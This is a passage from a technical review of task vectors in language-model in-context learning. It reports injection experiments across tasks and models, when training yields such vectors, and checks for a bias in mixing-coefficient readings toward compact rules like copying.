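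Replacing the answer positions also worked for capital cities, but at earlier layers than injecting the task vector did. The capital-city rule seems to start out spread over the demonstrations and then collect at the final arrow, whereas the string-length rule did not collect there. The same may be true of Li and colleagues' counting tasks, where the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy.

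### Tasks with several steps

Most studies of task vectors use a few dozen tasks with short answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) tested 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input and output pairs that larger models wrote. Many tasks have no single right answer, so another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10 for correctness and format. On 50 outputs, its scores agreed closely with a person's.

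The vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. Even at the best layer, Llama's average score for correctness was below 3 out of 10. The vectors worked well for single-step tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or turning it into a command. On tasks with several steps, the model often did no better with a vector than without one. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector only listed the three words in different orders. With demonstrations, it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal.

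Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so a vector can encode that the answer should be one of four labels without encoding what the labels mean. Two rules that use the same labels might then have nearly the same vector.

To see how a task with several steps works, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama turn descriptions of cars into short records, such as `{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}`. They compared a vector injected once, at the arrow before the record, with a series of vectors, each taken from the matching point in the last demonstration's record. These are the average probabilities of the right token over 100 descriptions:

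| Token to predict | No injection | One vector at the arrow | A vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The results for the values are the most convincing. The injected state came from a record with a green car, but it led the model to write "gray", the colour in the new description. The state therefore carried an instruction like "now give the colour", not the word "green". The results for the field names are weaker evidence, because the names are the same in every record, so the hidden state may just have contained the next word.

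The comparison also favours the series because it acts where the model predicts each token, while the single vector acts only once, several tokens earlier. But a reading at the final arrow has the same limitation. If two rules both begin with the colour and differ only in whether the city or the price comes next, the state at the arrow may contain nothing that distinguishes them. One would then have to read the state again just before the second field, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a usable representation forms just before each answer.

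Xiong and colleagues found a similar divide in four newer models. Task vectors reached 87–95% accuracy on converting text to upper case but only 1–9% on reversing a list, compared with 22–67% with demonstrations. The researchers then recorded how the demonstrations changed the output of every attention head and replayed those changes without the demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, replaying them at every position gave 39% on reversal, close to the 44% with demonstrations. Replaying them only at the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the markers around the query, gave 8%. Adding the positions of the query's words raised this to 18%, and adding the output positions instead gave 9%, so the model needed both to reach 39%. For translation, the fixed parts alone were enough.

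The result also depends on how the vector is extracted, so a failure with one kind of vector doesn't show that every kind will fail. Qwen3-8B scored 77% at removing duplicates from a list when given demonstrations, 9% with a task vector and 57% with a function vector.

### When does training produce a vector?

In large models, it is hard to know why one task has a vector and another doesn't. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studies the question in small models trained from scratch, mostly on linear regression.

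The models formed a usable vector only when the prompt began with a placeholder and the inputs and outputs then followed each other directly. When an arrow separated each input from its output, the models showed no sign of such a vector. The researchers suspect that large models use arrows to summarize the task because arrows already have a meaning in their training text.

Depth also mattered. The vectors were fairly clear in models with three to five layers and four to seven weights to infer. In deeper models, the information spread over several layers, perhaps because those models can work out the answer from the demonstrations without storing the task first. In some of the models, the vector was clearest after about four demonstrations, just before accuracy stopped improving, and then it faded, so more demonstrations can make a rule harder to read even though the model still follows it.

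The researchers also changed the training so that it penalized wrong predictions from an injected vector with no demonstrations, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions from demonstrations. In models with eight layers, ordinary training produced vectors that did little better than guessing. With the extra penalty, the vectors worked almost as well as demonstrations if they came from a middle or later layer.

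Both kinds of model learned about equally well from ordinary demonstrations, so you can't tell from a model's accuracy on a task whether it has a vector for that task. But the extra penalty helped on some unusual prompts, including ones in which the rule changed partway through.

### The bias towards compact rules

If a prompt contains "red blue red → red blue red" and "one two one → one two one", the rule could be to copy the list or to reverse it. In the experiments above, copying had a compact vector, at least for single letters, but reversal had almost none.

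An injection test on this prompt can provide evidence for copying but not for reversal. If the vector makes the model copy a new list, that is evidence that the model inferred copying. If the model had inferred reversal, the vector might do nothing, which would look like a failed extraction.

The mixing coefficient has a less visible problem. Let the first entry of a vector stand for the copying signal and the second for the list format. Reversal adds no signal of its own, so the reference vectors are $a = (4, 3)$ for copying and $b = (0, 3)$ for reversal. The ambiguous demonstrations all repeat their inputs, so suppose they produce the vector $v = (3, 3)$. The coefficient is then $12/16 = 0.75$.

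The vector lies exactly on the line between the references, so its distance from the line doesn't reveal a problem. The model could still reverse the next list, using information held at the positions of the query's words. The coefficient would be 0.75 whether the model copied or reversed the list, because it measures only how much copying the vector contains. A low coefficient wouldn't be good evidence of reversal either, since a model that had inferred no rule would also lack the copying signal.

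Testing the references on clear prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the coefficients for both rules would be as expected. The error appears only when a prompt evokes the compact rule but the model follows the other one.

Rules that are unfamiliar to the model, or that require tracking a long history, as Yan and colleagues' bracket sequences do, could have the same disadvantage.

### Checking both rules before trusting a reading

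Before reading an ambiguous prompt, researchers can measure how much of each rule a vector recovers on clear ones:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{baseline}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the accuracy with neither demonstrations nor a task vector, or the accuracy of guessing if there are only a few possible answers. By this measure, task vectors in Llama3.1-8B recover 88% of the benefit of demonstrations for upper case and 13% for reversal. For the first string-length task in LLaMA 7B, the vector from one prompt recovers 25%. The two rules have to give different answers to the queries, or a copying vector could appear to recover the other rule. If vectors recover much more of the benefit for one rule than for the other, that is a reason to distrust the reading. Copying and the past tense look like a safe pair,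 since vectors work well for both.

If one recovery is low, the next step is to try another kind of vector. Saglam and colleagues, for instance, use gradient descent to choose how much each attention head contributes, instead of ranking the heads. A trained vector, like those of Yang and colleagues, can help explain the failure, though it can't be used to read a prompt. If a trained vector makes the model reverse lists reliably, the model can use a single vector for reversal but doesn't produce one at the position being read. If training also fails, reversal probably needs information at several positions.

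Prompts in which only some demonstrations are ambiguous can test directly for the bias. Adding "red blue green → green blue red" to the lists above establishes that the rule is reversal, though the other demonstrations still suggest copying. If the model reverses the next list but the coefficient stays near 0.75, the vector reflects the rules that the demonstrations suggest rather than the rule that the model applies.

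Researchers should also report the reading's accuracy for each rule separately, because a reading that always indicates copying can score well overall and still be wrong on every prompt where the model reverses.

A rule that fails these checks may still be readable elsewhere. One could copy the hidden states at the demonstrated outputs of a clear reversal prompt into the ambiguous prompt, much as Zheng and colleagues did. If this makes the model start reversing new lists, but replacing the state at the final arrow does not, the demonstrated outputs are the better place to look, and a probe would have to read several of them together.
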